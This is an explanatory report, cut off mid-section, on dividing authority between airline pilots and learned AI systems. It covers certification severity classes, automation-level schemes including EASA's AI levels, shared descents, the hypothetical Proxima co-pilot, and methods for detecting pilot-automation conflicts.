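# Dividing authority between pilots and AI in the cockpit, and certifying what happens when they disagree

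## Background: the pilot's authority, learned systems and aircraft certification

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. Autopilots hold a course, alerting systems warn of danger, and on fly-by-wire aircraft computers interpret the pilot's control movements. Engineers wrote the logic of nearly all this equipment explicitly, and it is called conventional automation in this report. Developers are now building learned systems for the cockpit, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data or in simulation. Such a system may advise the pilot, act under the pilot's supervision, or act against the pilot's command. Each arrangement raises the questions of who should prevail when pilot and system disagree, and what a manufacturer can show a regulator about how safe they are together.

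Suppose an aircraft approaching a wet runway is fast and a little above the glide path at 500 feet. A learned system advises a go-around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away to try again. The captain sees the speed coming down and wants to land. At a normal rate of descent, the runway is about 40 seconds away. This is a disagreement in the strict sense because the pilot's and the system's assessments of the same task are incompatible, and only one of the two actions can happen.

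Airline policy would often favour the system, but pilots would usually land anyway. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) says that about 4 percent of approaches don't meet the criteria for a stable approach, such as limits on speed and descent rate, and that crews break off only about 3 percent of those to go around.

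The other 388 crews did not necessarily judge badly. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the full report behind those figures, found that pilots consider the criteria unrealistic for daily operations. Crews also reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft performance limit, in one out of ten go-arounds. However, a Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) concluded that a go-around could have prevented 83 percent of them. Blajev and Curtis also claim that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents. They appear to have multiplied 83 percent by the 65 percent of accidents that happen during approach and landing, so the figure is valid only if the finding about excursions also applies to every other kind of accident in that phase. They recommend that airlines that can install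 automated alerts for unstable approaches make it a priority, which is close to the case above.

Authority, control, responsibility and ability are distinct in the cockpit, though people often use the words interchangeably. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines authority as the ability to make a decision without needing the other party's approval. Control belongs to whichever pilot or system is steering the aircraft at that moment, and on many approaches that is the autopilot. Responsibility falls on the person who must answer for the outcome. Ability is competence at the task, and the pilot and the system may each be better at different parts of a decision. For example, the system may predict the stopping distance better than the captain, while the captain has noticed a storm cell on the climb-out path that the system cannot detect.

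If the system only advises, the captain keeps authority and responsibility, although the other pilot may have control and the system may have greater ability on one narrow question. If the system can start a climb by itself, some authority has moved to it, but the captain is still legally responsible.

### The pilot in command and the second pilot

The US regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) makes one person, the pilot in command, "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and must send a written report if the regulator asks for one.

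The international equivalent separates control from responsibility more plainly. *Rules of the Air* (2024), the standards set by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, makes the pilot in command responsible for complying with the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". A separate clause gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft's disposition, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats that clause word for word.

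For airlines, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also gives the pilot in command full authority over the other crewmembers and their duties, even if the pilot holds no certificate to perform those duties. A learned system is neither a pilot in command nor a crewmember, and on a plain reading of these clauses, its advice to go around has no more legal standing than an instrument reading. The captain has the authority to ignore that advice, though doing so may be foolish.

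Daily practice is less hierarchical than the law. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), advisory guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls for one pilot to be the pilot flying and the other the pilot monitoring at every moment of the flight. The pilot flying manages the flight path and stays engaged in that task even when the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The roles don't depend on rank, so the captain may well be the one monitoring. When the pilots swap roles, one assigns the role aloud, the other accepts it aloud, and they exchange a short briefing on the state of the aircraft.

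The same guidance includes a procedure for disagreement. If the instrument shows the aircraft one mark above the glide path, the pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high". The pilot flying should answer "correcting" and make the correction. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two successive challenges, the airline's procedures may have the pilot monitoring call "I have control, going around" and fly the go-around. The FAA leaves each airline to set the size of deviation that calls for a challenge, the words to use and the conditions for taking over.

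Silence or inaction, which may mean that the pilot flying is incapacitated, triggers the takeover. Nobody has to establish which pilot is the better judge of the approach. A first officer who takes over from a captain acquires control for a specific, conservative purpose, and the captain, if fit, remains in command. The procedure does not cover a captain who answers the challenge clearly, gives a reason and keeps descending. When the challenger is a machine, that case is harder than silence or inaction.

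Crews learned to challenge the captain only after accidents. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz (2023) recall the 1977 Tenerife collision, the deadliest accident in aviation history, which happened partly because junior crew were reluctant to question the captain. The researchers nevertheless describe the aviation co-pilot as "subservient to direction from the pilot" and recommend that AI systems fill that role. A real first officer has somewhat more power than this description suggests, and under some conditions may take the controls without asking. Much of the dispute about cockpit AI is over whether a learned system should ever have the same power.

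### How a learned system differs from conventional automation

A conventional alert for unstable approaches might sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its speed exceeds the target by more than a set margin. An engineer chose the height and the margin. Anyone with the documents can trace the warning to a requirement, and a tester can check values on either side of the limit.

A learned version is trained on records of many thousands of approaches. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit those records. In flight, the model uses speed, height, wind and perhaps a camera image to estimate, for example, the probability of running off the end of the runway. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, said in Muntean's May 2026 CNN report, *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, that developers design the newer AI-assisted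 systems to handle a wider range of unexpected situations than rule-based automation can. He added that the industry still has a long way to go in hardening the technology and earning trust.

The evidence for such a model is statistical. A developer can report how often the model was right on a set of test cases, which is weaker evidence than showing that the software meets each written requirement. Once the developer has frozen the parameters after training, the model can give the same output every time for the same input, but how it will respond to untested inputs remains uncertain.

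Training data limit what test results can show. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor information among the conditions that may change a model's behaviour. All of these are likely to be scarce in operational records. Engineers therefore define an operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed and tested the component.

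The go-around figures show how training data can mislead even inside that domain. Pilots land from about 388 of every 400 unstable approaches and go around from the other 12, so a model trained to imitate them would learn to recommend landing. Training the model to predict runway excursions instead would avoid copying the pilots' tendency to land, but excursions are so rare that it would have few examples to learn from.

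Finally, the reasons for a learned model's output are hard to inspect. Conventional automation can also confuse people, and the FAA warns that pilots may have an incomplete or inaccurate understanding of what an autoflight system does in its various modes. But an engineer can find the explanation for a conventional system's behavior in its program logic. With a learned model, the engineer may be in much the same position as the pilot, because the output results from relationships across a great many parameters, and no one wrote those relationships down. The captain at 500 feet therefore has difficulty telling whether the system has detected something real or received an input unlike anything in its training. Retraining the model on new data may improve it, but it is then unclear how much of the old evidence still applies.

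### Severity, probability and assurance

Regulators assess how severe each failure would be and require the more severe ones to be rarer. They do not require proof that a system will never fail. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes. The table lists these classes and adds the assurance level each requires in the simplest case, using the letters from DO-178, the industry standard for airborne software.

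| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too burdened to perform tasks reliably | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | 10⁻³ or less | D |
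| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion flight hours, is derived from the accident record. Advisory material to JAR-25, the older European code for large aeroplanes, started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Allotting a tenth of that risk to aircraft systems gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. The last step, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains it, assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing by 100 limits each condition to one occurrence in 10⁹ hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. At the permitted rate, any one such condition would be expected to occur 0.09 times over the life of the whole fleet.

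Another requirement that matters for a learned system is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, in principle however improbable that failure is. Designers therefore ensure that a catastrophe would require a combination of failures. If a backup has a one in a thousand chance of having already failed unnoticed, the main system can fail at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour and the combined rate is still about 10⁻⁹ per hour, provided that the two failures are independent.

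The other requirement concerns mistakes in the design. Engineers once found these by testing simple systems exhaustively. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex systems, and relies on development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The assurance level sets how rigorous that process must be. It is not a measured failure rate, so building software to level A does not certify that it errs less than once in a billion hours.

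The safety analysis assigns no probability to pilot error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible at present to quantify. The analysis may assume that the crew successfully takes the action a failure requires, provided they can recognise the indication of the failure and the action does not overload them. This assumption is workable for a warning light with a checklist, but it is a much bigger one when the crew must decide in seconds that a usually reliable advisory system is wrong.

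The division of authority directly affects the severity class. If the system can only recommend a go-around, bad advice adds some workload and perhaps leads to an unnecessary climb, as long as the pilot really can reject it. If the system can command the climb, it might pitch the aircraft up just above the runway at low speed, and the manufacturer would have to consider a hazardous or catastrophic classification. The same trained model, with the same error rate, would then need far stronger evidence.

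### What is flying now

A system from the American company Merlin Labs already handles the controls of a small aircraft under supervision. Muntean flew in the company's Cessna Caravan, which was labelled "experimental". The system used a language model to follow instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered by radio in a synthetic voice. It turned to a new course after the test pilot said "Authorize", so the pilot kept authority over the turn while the system had control. It later flew the approach down to touchdown in a slight crosswind. Muntean does not describe how the system computes its control movements, so the flight is not clear evidence of a learned model steering an aircraft.

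Merlin says it has completed hundreds of test flights and is working towards FAA certification. Its chief executive, Matthew George, argues that human error causes 80 percent of accidents. That figure does not count the flights that pilots rescued, so it cannot by itself show how much safer an aircraft would be if authority shifted to a machine. George speaks of putting AI "alongside human pilots". Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, accepts new technology as support but insists on two pilots on every airline flight deck.

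Other developers limit their systems to giving advice. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew to organise operational information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. According to the trade publication AVweb, EASA chose it in 2026 as one of 10 finalists from 50 entries in a competition for AI projects, but this does not approve it for use in flight. The company says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that the crew can trace the software's reasoning. EASA classifies AI systems by level according to their functions and the authority left to the human. It is still working through comments on its first proposed AI rules.

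As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly announced civil certification of a learned system with authority over the flight controls of a crewed airliner. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that AI has supporting roles across commercial aviation but, in the words of a companion headline, "still isn't flying the airplane". The magazine expects manufacturers to seek certification first for narrow applications that engineers can verify thoroughly.

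## Ways of dividing authority

A system that recommends a go-around is far from one that flies the go-around by itself, and designers can stop at many points in between. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ranked these points in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the form that later researchers usually cite, their ten levels are roughly these:

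1. The computer gives no help and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts and informs the human only when its own logic calls for it.
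10. It decides and acts without regard to the human.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most in a cockpit because it changes what happens when the pilot doesn't respond. A level 5 system waits for approval, as Merlin's test aircraft did until the pilot said "Authorize", while a level 6 system acts unless the pilot objects in time. If the captain is too busy at 500 feet to answer the advice to go around, a level 5 system lets the landing continue, but a level 6 system starts the climb.

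A single level of automation is often too coarse to describe a whole system. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), split the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The go-around adviser ranks high on the first two because it collects its own data and estimates the risk of a runway excursion unaided. It ranks around level 4 on deciding, since it recommends one option, and at level 1 on acting. An ordinary autopilot is nearly the reverse, since the pilot selects the altitude and heading and the autopilot moves the controls many times a second to reach them. Averaging each system's levels across the four functions might make the two look alike.

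Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed choosing the level of automation for each function by its effects on people, including workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome. These criteria give a reason to automate analysis heavily while leaving the decision to the pilot. However, the functions are not as separate as the model suggests. A captain who sees only a high estimated risk of overrunning the runway, and cannot check the data behind it, has little left to decide.

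### EASA's AI levels

EASA built its classification on the same four functions. It also drew on HARVIS, a research project on cockpit assistants, which distinguished automation that supports a person in a function from automation that performs the function. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI, non-binding guidance published in March 2024, EASA then divided the automatic functions by how closely a human oversees them.

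| AI level | What the system does | Human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the human in acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the human in choosing a course of action | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, with *directed* decisions | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically, *supervised* | Partial |
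| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, *safeguarded* | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, *non-supervised* | Absent |

Under directed operation, the pilot can monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. Under supervised operation, the pilot can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions in "relative independence" while the pilot and system maintain a shared picture of the situation. Under safeguarded operation, the human can override selected decisions and actions after an alert, when safety or security requires it. Under non-supervised operation, no human takes part or can override the system.

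The boundary between 1B and 2A separates decision support from automatic execution. A system is at 1B if it suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change, and at 2A if it configures the aircraft for the approach once the pilot has decided to begin it. EASA is not fully consistent about who acts at Level 1. In its overview it leaves all actions at that level to the human, but in a later note it allows some automatic action there and treats it as irrelevant to the classification.

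Level 2A covers more than the word "directed" suggests. EASA includes a system that, at the height where the crew must either continue or go around, decides to proceed with an automatic landing. The pilot can overrule it and go around, but the system still has some authority by EASA's definition, because the landing continues without needing the pilot's approval. A pilot with "full" authority in the table can therefore reverse any decision but doesn't necessarily make every one.

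EASA calls 2A cooperation, in which the system helps the pilot achieve the pilot's own goal. It calls 2B collaboration, in which the pilot and system work towards a shared goal and communication is essential. At 2B the system takes over some authority for decisions, shares its assessment of the situation and helps redistribute tasks as the flight develops.

A Boeing auto-taxi system shows how hard it can be to classify a real design as 2A or 2B. The system listens to the ground controller's clearance, plans a route, waits for the crew to confirm it and then steers the aircraft along it. It also reads the clearance back to the controller without asking the pilots first. The case study in Issue 02 acknowledges that this gives the pilots only partial authority, a mark of 2B, but assigns the system to 2A as the closest match overall. Elsewhere in Issue 02, EASA tells applicants to use the highest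 level that any part of the system meets, and to assume the higher level if in doubt. Under that rule, the auto-taxi system would be 2B.

The boundary between Levels 2B and 3A depends on when the human can intervene. At Level 2, the pilot must be able to intervene in every decision or action. At Level 3A, the human can override the AI only where safety requires it. EASA gives the example of an operator who watches a fleet of drones and terminates one flight after an alert.

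Neither level fits a system that may hold a climb against the command of a captain at the controls. It isn't Level 2, because the captain cannot cancel the climb. It doesn't fit 3A well either, because a captain who wants to descend would usually claim that safety requires it. 3B assumes that no human is involved. On a plain reading, Issue 02 has no level for a machine that can overrule a pilot who is present.

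### Changes to the levels since 2024

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal is meant to prepare the industry for requirements on Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority and treats safety impact as an additional criterion. A system with no authority can still have a large effect on safety. For example, if a 1A display shows the wrong runway position in fog, the crew could fly into the ground.

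Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper followed in June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the draft covers Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The agency took comments until 12 August.

The classification now also has a Level 0. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, defines it as automatically acquiring and analysing information, with no direct interaction with a user and no link to decision-making. A model that sorts sensor recordings in the background would probably qualify. Level 0 differs from Level 1 only in whether a person deals directly with the system, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03. The same model would move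 to Level 1 if its output appeared on the pilot's display.

EASA still describes the core of Level 2 as automatic decisions or actions under human oversight. Issue 02 used "human-AI teaming" for all of Level 2, but mefby reports that the new draft uses it only for 2B.

Level 3 has changed more. The September paper describes operations with "limited or no real-time human end-user intervention", whereas Issue 02 described giving the system full authority. mefby reports that the new draft keeps full authority and adds two ways of overseeing the system. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring in place of a person. Both assume that the human has left the flight deck or has only a distant role, so they don't fill the gap for a crewed cockpit.

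### How tasks move during a flight

An AI level describes a system's capability, but pilots also need to know who is doing what at a given moment. EASA distinguishes the allocation scheme, which covers every task that either party may receive, from the allocation pattern, which is the division in force at that moment. In EASA's example, the scheme for a system that manages altitude might let it move the horizontal control surfaces, extend or retract the flaps, engage the autopilot and set thrust, but nothing else. In cruise, the pattern might have the system control only speed. During the initial climb, it might also control the flaps and the aircraft's attitude.

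The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. At 2A the designers also set the pattern in advance, though they could presumably plan one division of tasks for the climb and another for cruise. At 2B the pattern is dynamic, so the pilot and system can redistribute tasks in response to unplanned events.

Under Objective HF-09 in Issue 02, the developer should give a system the ability "to modify and/or to accept the modification of" the pattern of task allocation. This covers both a system that only follows the pilot's reassignments and one that can make its own. In EASA's examples, the pilot makes the change, such as by telling the system to handle communications for the rest of the flight or asking it to run a single check while the pilot is on the radio. But the explanatory text also mentions a system that adjusts the allocation in real time, and it allows airlines to tailor the system to their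 operations.

EASA requires the pilot and the AI system to stay involved enough to react to any adjustment, and to know how much of the situation the other understands. It does not specify whether the pilot must accept a task before the system hands it over, or whether either may refuse. Human crews have a firmer rule, which is to exchange roles aloud. Without an equivalent, both the pilot and the system could end up responsible for a task, or neither could. Objectives HF-04 to HF-08 cover how the two challenge each other's decisions, not how they hand over tasks.

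EASA assigns a system one AI level, based on its full capability, which stays fixed even when tasks move between the pilot and the AI. The level is static because it helps to determine what the developer must demonstrate before the system enters service. A virtual co-pilot that spends most of a flight displaying information and takes some decisions for five minutes is a 2B system throughout. Other schemes track the degree of automation in use, which may fall after a failure or rise in cruise. Applicants must also classify the system by its high-level tasks, such as descending the aircraft. If they split it into very small functions, they would find some that no pilot ever oversees, such as filtering a signal, and assign too high a level.

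### Sharing a descent

EASA illustrates Level 2B with a descent in which the pilot and the system share the goal of managing the flight profile. The system is responsible for speed and operates the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot is responsible for attitude and trim and does not touch the throttle. This satisfies EASA's rule that a task may belong to either party but never to both at once. Pilots already divide work with conventional automation in a similar way when they fly by hand with the autothrottle on.

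The tasks are separate on paper, but the aircraft's motion connects them. Along the flight path,

acceleration = (thrust − drag) / mass + g × sin(descent angle),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The system controls the first term through the throttle and airbrakes, and the pilot controls the second by raising or lowering the nose. Suppose the aircraft is descending steadily at 3 degrees and the pilot steepens the path to 5 degrees to get below a cloud layer. If thrust and drag stayed the same, the aircraft would gain about two-thirds of a knot every second, or 13 knots in 20 seconds.

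The system responds by reducing thrust and then extending the airbrakes. Once the engines are at idle and the airbrakes are fully out, it has no other way to slow the aircraft. The speed keeps rising, and only the pilot can stop it, by raising the nose. The pilot now controls the speed, even though the allocation pattern has not changed and the system still holds the speed task.

The system's actions can also affect what the pilot controls. Extending the airbrakes reduces lift and can change the aircraft's pitch, which the pilot then has to correct. On aircraft with engines below the wings, added thrust tends to push the nose up. A pilot who feels the nose move may not know that the system caused it.

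The pilot controlling attitude and the system controlling speed may each be performing their own task correctly, and neither has touched the other's controls. If a disagreement requires incompatible commands on the same task, they disagree only about the larger task of descending the aircraft, where the pilot wants a steeper path than the system's speed target allows. Software that checked for two parties commanding the same lever would miss this conflict. Designers could reduce the problem by having the system warn the pilot before it has no more drag to add, or by agreeing beforehand whether path or speed takes priority, but dividing the tasks doesn't provide either safeguard.

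### Proxima, the virtual co-pilot

The larger example in Issue 02 is Proxima, a hypothetical virtual co-pilot for large transport aeroplanes with a single pilot. A task force of EASA's Scientific Committee devised it because EASA found no compelling Level 2 system outside research to use as a reference. Pilots' unions object to flying such aeroplanes with a single pilot, but the example shows what EASA expects a 2B system to do at its full potential.

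The scenario begins as a flight from Paris to Frankfurt descends through about 10,000 feet. A failure in the automated flight control system disconnects the autopilot, and the pilot decides to fly the rest of the approach by hand. Proxima can enter navigation data, handle communications, identify and manage failures, and configure the aircraft for landing, including extending the landing gear. It can talk with the pilot in natural language, argue for a course of action and answer follow-up questions. Cameras, eye tracking and sensors that measure grip force and skin conductivity could help it estimate the pilot's workload.

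A dynamic pattern is useful here because the pilot has just acquired a demanding task, and Proxima can take on others without any change to the scheme. But its actions still affect the aircraft the pilot is flying by hand. Extending the gear adds drag and changes the handling. EASA uses gear extension as an example in its guidance on explanations and asks that the system inform the crew beforehand, but leaves open whether the crew must acknowledge the message. If acknowledgement is required, Proxima would be close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the gear would stay up if the pilot was too busy to answer. Otherwise, Proxima would be at level 6 or 7, and the gear would come down without an answer.

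EASA justifies the 2B classification partly by saying that the pilot oversees Proxima's decisions and can override them. Yet Proxima is also supposed to detect an incapacitated pilot and adapt its support, at which point nobody on the flight deck can do either. If the designers intend Proxima to continue the flight and land, it would seem to belong at Level 3 from the start, because a system's highest capability determines its level. The case study gives no procedure for incapacitation. It states only that Proxima should monitor the aircraft's position and "intervene where appropriate", and that last phrase is what a developer would most need to define.

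### Matching authority with ability and responsibility

Proxima's pilot would have responsibilities similar to those of a captain in a two-pilot crew, but less authority over certain tasks. Frank Flemisch, a German human factors researcher, and his colleagues examined this kind of mismatch in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (2012), mainly with examples from highly automated cars. They argued that ability, authority, control and responsibility must be consistent with one another. A person or machine must be able to control a task before being given authority over it, and nobody should be responsible for an outcome without enough authority and ability to influence it.

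By this standard, an override button is not enough on its own. The pilot also needs time to use it, enough information to know when to use it, and the skill to take over afterwards. A pilot flying by hand after an autopilot failure may have the authority to cancel Proxima's decisions but little ability to examine them.

One reply is that captains already answer for work they don't do themselves, such as a first officer's radio calls, and that this arrangement works. But the first officer is a licensed professional who also answers for any mistake, and the captain has some basis for judging which tasks a colleague can handle. A pilot may have no such basis for judging a learned system that performs well until conditions fall outside its operational design domain.

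Flemisch and his colleagues considered transitions especially difficult because ability can change quickly. If the pilot faints or the system loses a sensor, authority should move to the party that can still perform the task. But someone must first establish that the ability is gone, and the pilot and the system may disagree about that. A captain who is slow to respond may be incapacitated or thinking. The consistency principle works well for finding bad allocations at the design stage, but it is harder to apply in the seconds when abilities are in doubt.

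The main objection to level schemes, even when they allocate authority consistently, is that a level establishes who may act but not how a conflict ends. Suppose a 2A system starts a go-around just above the runway and the captain wants to land. Formally, the captain can override it. But stopping a climb near the ground to resume a landing is usually more dangerous than abandoning a landing to climb, and the level treats both overrides alike.

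A working rule would have to specify which action continues while the pilot and the system disagree, and for how long. It would also have to specify whether the system may repeat a command the pilot has cancelled, and who controls the task afterwards. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 provides part of such a rule, a period for a veto, but does not set its length. Two aircraft with the same AI level could resolve the same disagreement in opposite ways.

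## How a disagreement is recognised

A rule for settling a conflict can take effect only after the pilot or the system has noticed the conflict. On the approach to the wet runway, the conflict is obvious because the system announces its advice and the captain keeps descending. Other conflicts are harder to see, and the information needed to resolve them depends on what the disagreement is about.

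### What pilots and systems disagree about

The pilot and the system may disagree about the facts. For example, the system's data may include a half-hour-old report of standing water on the runway, while the captain has just heard the crew ahead describe good braking. Comparing the age and source of the two reports could settle the disagreement quickly.

The captain and the system may also agree on the facts but differ over the forecast. For example, when the aircraft is 15 knots too fast, the system may predict that it will still be 10 knots too fast at the start of the runway, while the captain expects the extra drag from the flaps to remove the excess. Waiting 20 seconds will show which forecast is better, but will use up half the time left to act.

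More data may not resolve a disagreement between a pilot and an AI system when their goals differ. A captain with a passenger in cardiac arrest may accept a higher risk of running off the runway to reach an ambulance sooner. A system trained only to minimise that risk would recommend a go-around, even if its estimate of the risk matched the captain's.

Finally, the two may differ only about the action. Suppose they have agreed to go around and to avoid a storm cell straight ahead. The captain turns left while the system's guidance calls for a right turn, although either turn would work.

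*Conflict prediction in human-machine systems* (2013), from the French aerospace institute ISAE, traces conflicts to an abandoned plan, the human's mistaken understanding of the situation, or both. With a machine-learning system, the machine's representation of the situation may equally be the mistaken one.

A pilot and a system can also work against each other without either recognising the conflict. For example, a pilot may ease the nose down by hand while the system, correcting for an apparent gust, trims it up. The pilot feels resistance, blames turbulence and pushes harder. The system registers a larger deviation and adds more trim. Neither has a record of the other's command, so neither raises an alert, and the aircraft may pitch up sharply when the pilot relaxes the pressure. Software could detect the conflict by comparing the two sets of commands and checking for opposition that lasts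 more than a moment. Monitoring only the flight path would miss it, because the opposing commands may cancel out.

### From flight data to an alert

To detect a conflict, a system first needs an estimate of the situation. EASA calls this a "situation representation", partly to avoid personifying AI. It covers the pilot's state as well as the aircraft and its surroundings. Under Objective HF-03 in Issue 02, the system should be able to change its representation at the pilot's request. This is useful when the system has an outdated runway report. But if the pilot is mistaken, the change could erase a real disagreement, so the system should keep the original data alongside the correction.

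The system must next infer what the pilot intends. In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron describe an early method that reconstructs what a pilot has done by comparing flight parameters with models of the mission and its procedures. They based conflict detection on what matters for achieving the mission, so harmless departures from procedure should not count as conflicts.

The system can also infer intention from probabilities. Crews go around from about 3 percent of unstable approaches, so that is the starting probability that the captain is beginning a go-around. Suppose the captain then adds thrust, and that pilots add this much in 95 percent of go-arounds but also in 5 percent of continued landings, to counter a change in the wind. These rates are invented, as are those for pitch below. The chance of a go-around rises to 37 percent. If the nose then rises in a way typical of 90 percent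 of go-arounds and 2 percent of landings, the chance reaches 96 percent, assuming the two signs are independent once the intention is known. In this example, a single control movement is weak evidence. A captain who has decided to go around but has not yet moved a lever gives the system no evidence, so it may recommend what the captain is about to do anyway.

The system must then predict the outcome of both landing and going around. At the same braking force, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so touching down at 150 knots instead of 140 adds about 15 percent. Crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one out of ten go-arounds, so a system that calculated only the dangers of landing would recommend going around too often.

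Last comes a threshold for speaking up. Let *p* be the probability that the pilot's choice is wrong, *M* the cost of staying silent when it is, and *F* the cost of an unnecessary alert. An alert is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If silence would do 99 times as much harm as a false alert, the system should issue an alert whenever *p* exceeds 1 percent. Letting the same system take the controls would require a much higher threshold, because an unnecessary climb near the ground does far more harm than an unnecessary message.

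### A model of conflicts that pilots miss

Designers can look for some conflicts before an aircraft flies. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) searched an autopilot's logic for mode changes that a pilot might not notice.

A Petri net is a diagram of places and transitions. Tokens in the places mark the current state, and a transition can move them only if every place leading into it holds enough tokens. In this model, one token marks the autopilot's actual mode and another marks the mode the pilot has reason to think it is in. When the pilot selects a climb, both tokens move from "level" to "climb". When the autopilot changes mode by itself and the pilot misses the indication, only the autopilot's token moves. Any later transition that needs both tokens in "level" is now dead, meaning it can never move tokens. A computer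 can search for dead transitions without a list of every possible misunderstanding, and the researchers thought such a list would be almost impossible to compile.

The search covers three patterns: the autopilot changes mode unprompted, the autopilot cancels the pilot's command, or one pilot action has an unexpected side effect, such as a change to the lateral mode that also alters the vertical one. Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot based on several modern ones and found three dead transitions in its logic, all of the first pattern. They then tested 10 general aviation pilots in a simulator to see whether these transitions produced real conflicts.

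| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced the conflict | Noticed it | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of levelling off, to avoid overspeed | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, so the climb continued past the target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off instead of descending, because its overspeed protection clashed with the selected altitude | 9 | 8 | 1 |

In the first situation, the controller had ordered the pilots to level off because of another aircraft 600 feet above. They had to stay at least 500 feet from it, which left a margin of 100 feet. At a steady climb of 1,000 feet a minute, their aircraft would use that up in six seconds. The cockpit display showed the change, but the pilots were busy programming the autopilot with new instructions. According to the paper's abstract, eight pilots noticed nothing, but its table of individual results shows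 seven.

All the pilots noticed the second conflict, probably because they were watching the altimeter as the aircraft neared its target altitude. The overspeed alarm had suppressed the autopilot-disconnect alarm. Pilots only had to press one button to fix the problem, but they took between 3 and 37 seconds to make their first relevant move. Two of the three who failed made that move within nine seconds, so fast recognition was not enough. In the third situation, only one pilot reported understanding what the autopilot had done, and the others concluded that the autopilot had failed.

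These results are striking because the researchers had warned the pilots to expect abnormal situations. The pilots also had to recite the autopilot's logic correctly at least twice, and they practised recovering from all three situations during an hour of training. But they had less experience with automation than airline pilots. They also all met the conflicts in the same order, so differences in workload and practice may explain part of the contrast between the conflicts.

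The method may miss some conflicts, and it cannot rank the ones it finds. It flagged all three transitions in the same way, though pilots handled the second far better than the others. It also requires knowledge of the autopilot's logic, which a learned model does not provide in the same form. Designers could still apply it to the modes around the model, such as advising, waiting for approval and acting. That would expose a system that began to act without the pilot noticing. It would not expose a disagreement over whether the aircraft could stop on a wet runway, which can occur even when the pilot knows exactly which mode is active.

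Detecting a missed mode change during flight is harder, because the software has no sure way of detecting what the pilot has seen. Pizziol and colleagues were developing a version that, when a pilot appeared to make an error, would check whether missing an earlier indication would make the action reasonable. They assume in their model that pilots miss indications more often than they make slips.

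### EASA's objectives for challenging a decision

EASA wrote Objectives HF-04 to HF-08 with Level 2B systems in mind, so a Level 1B advisory system could fall outside them even though it regularly disagrees with pilots.

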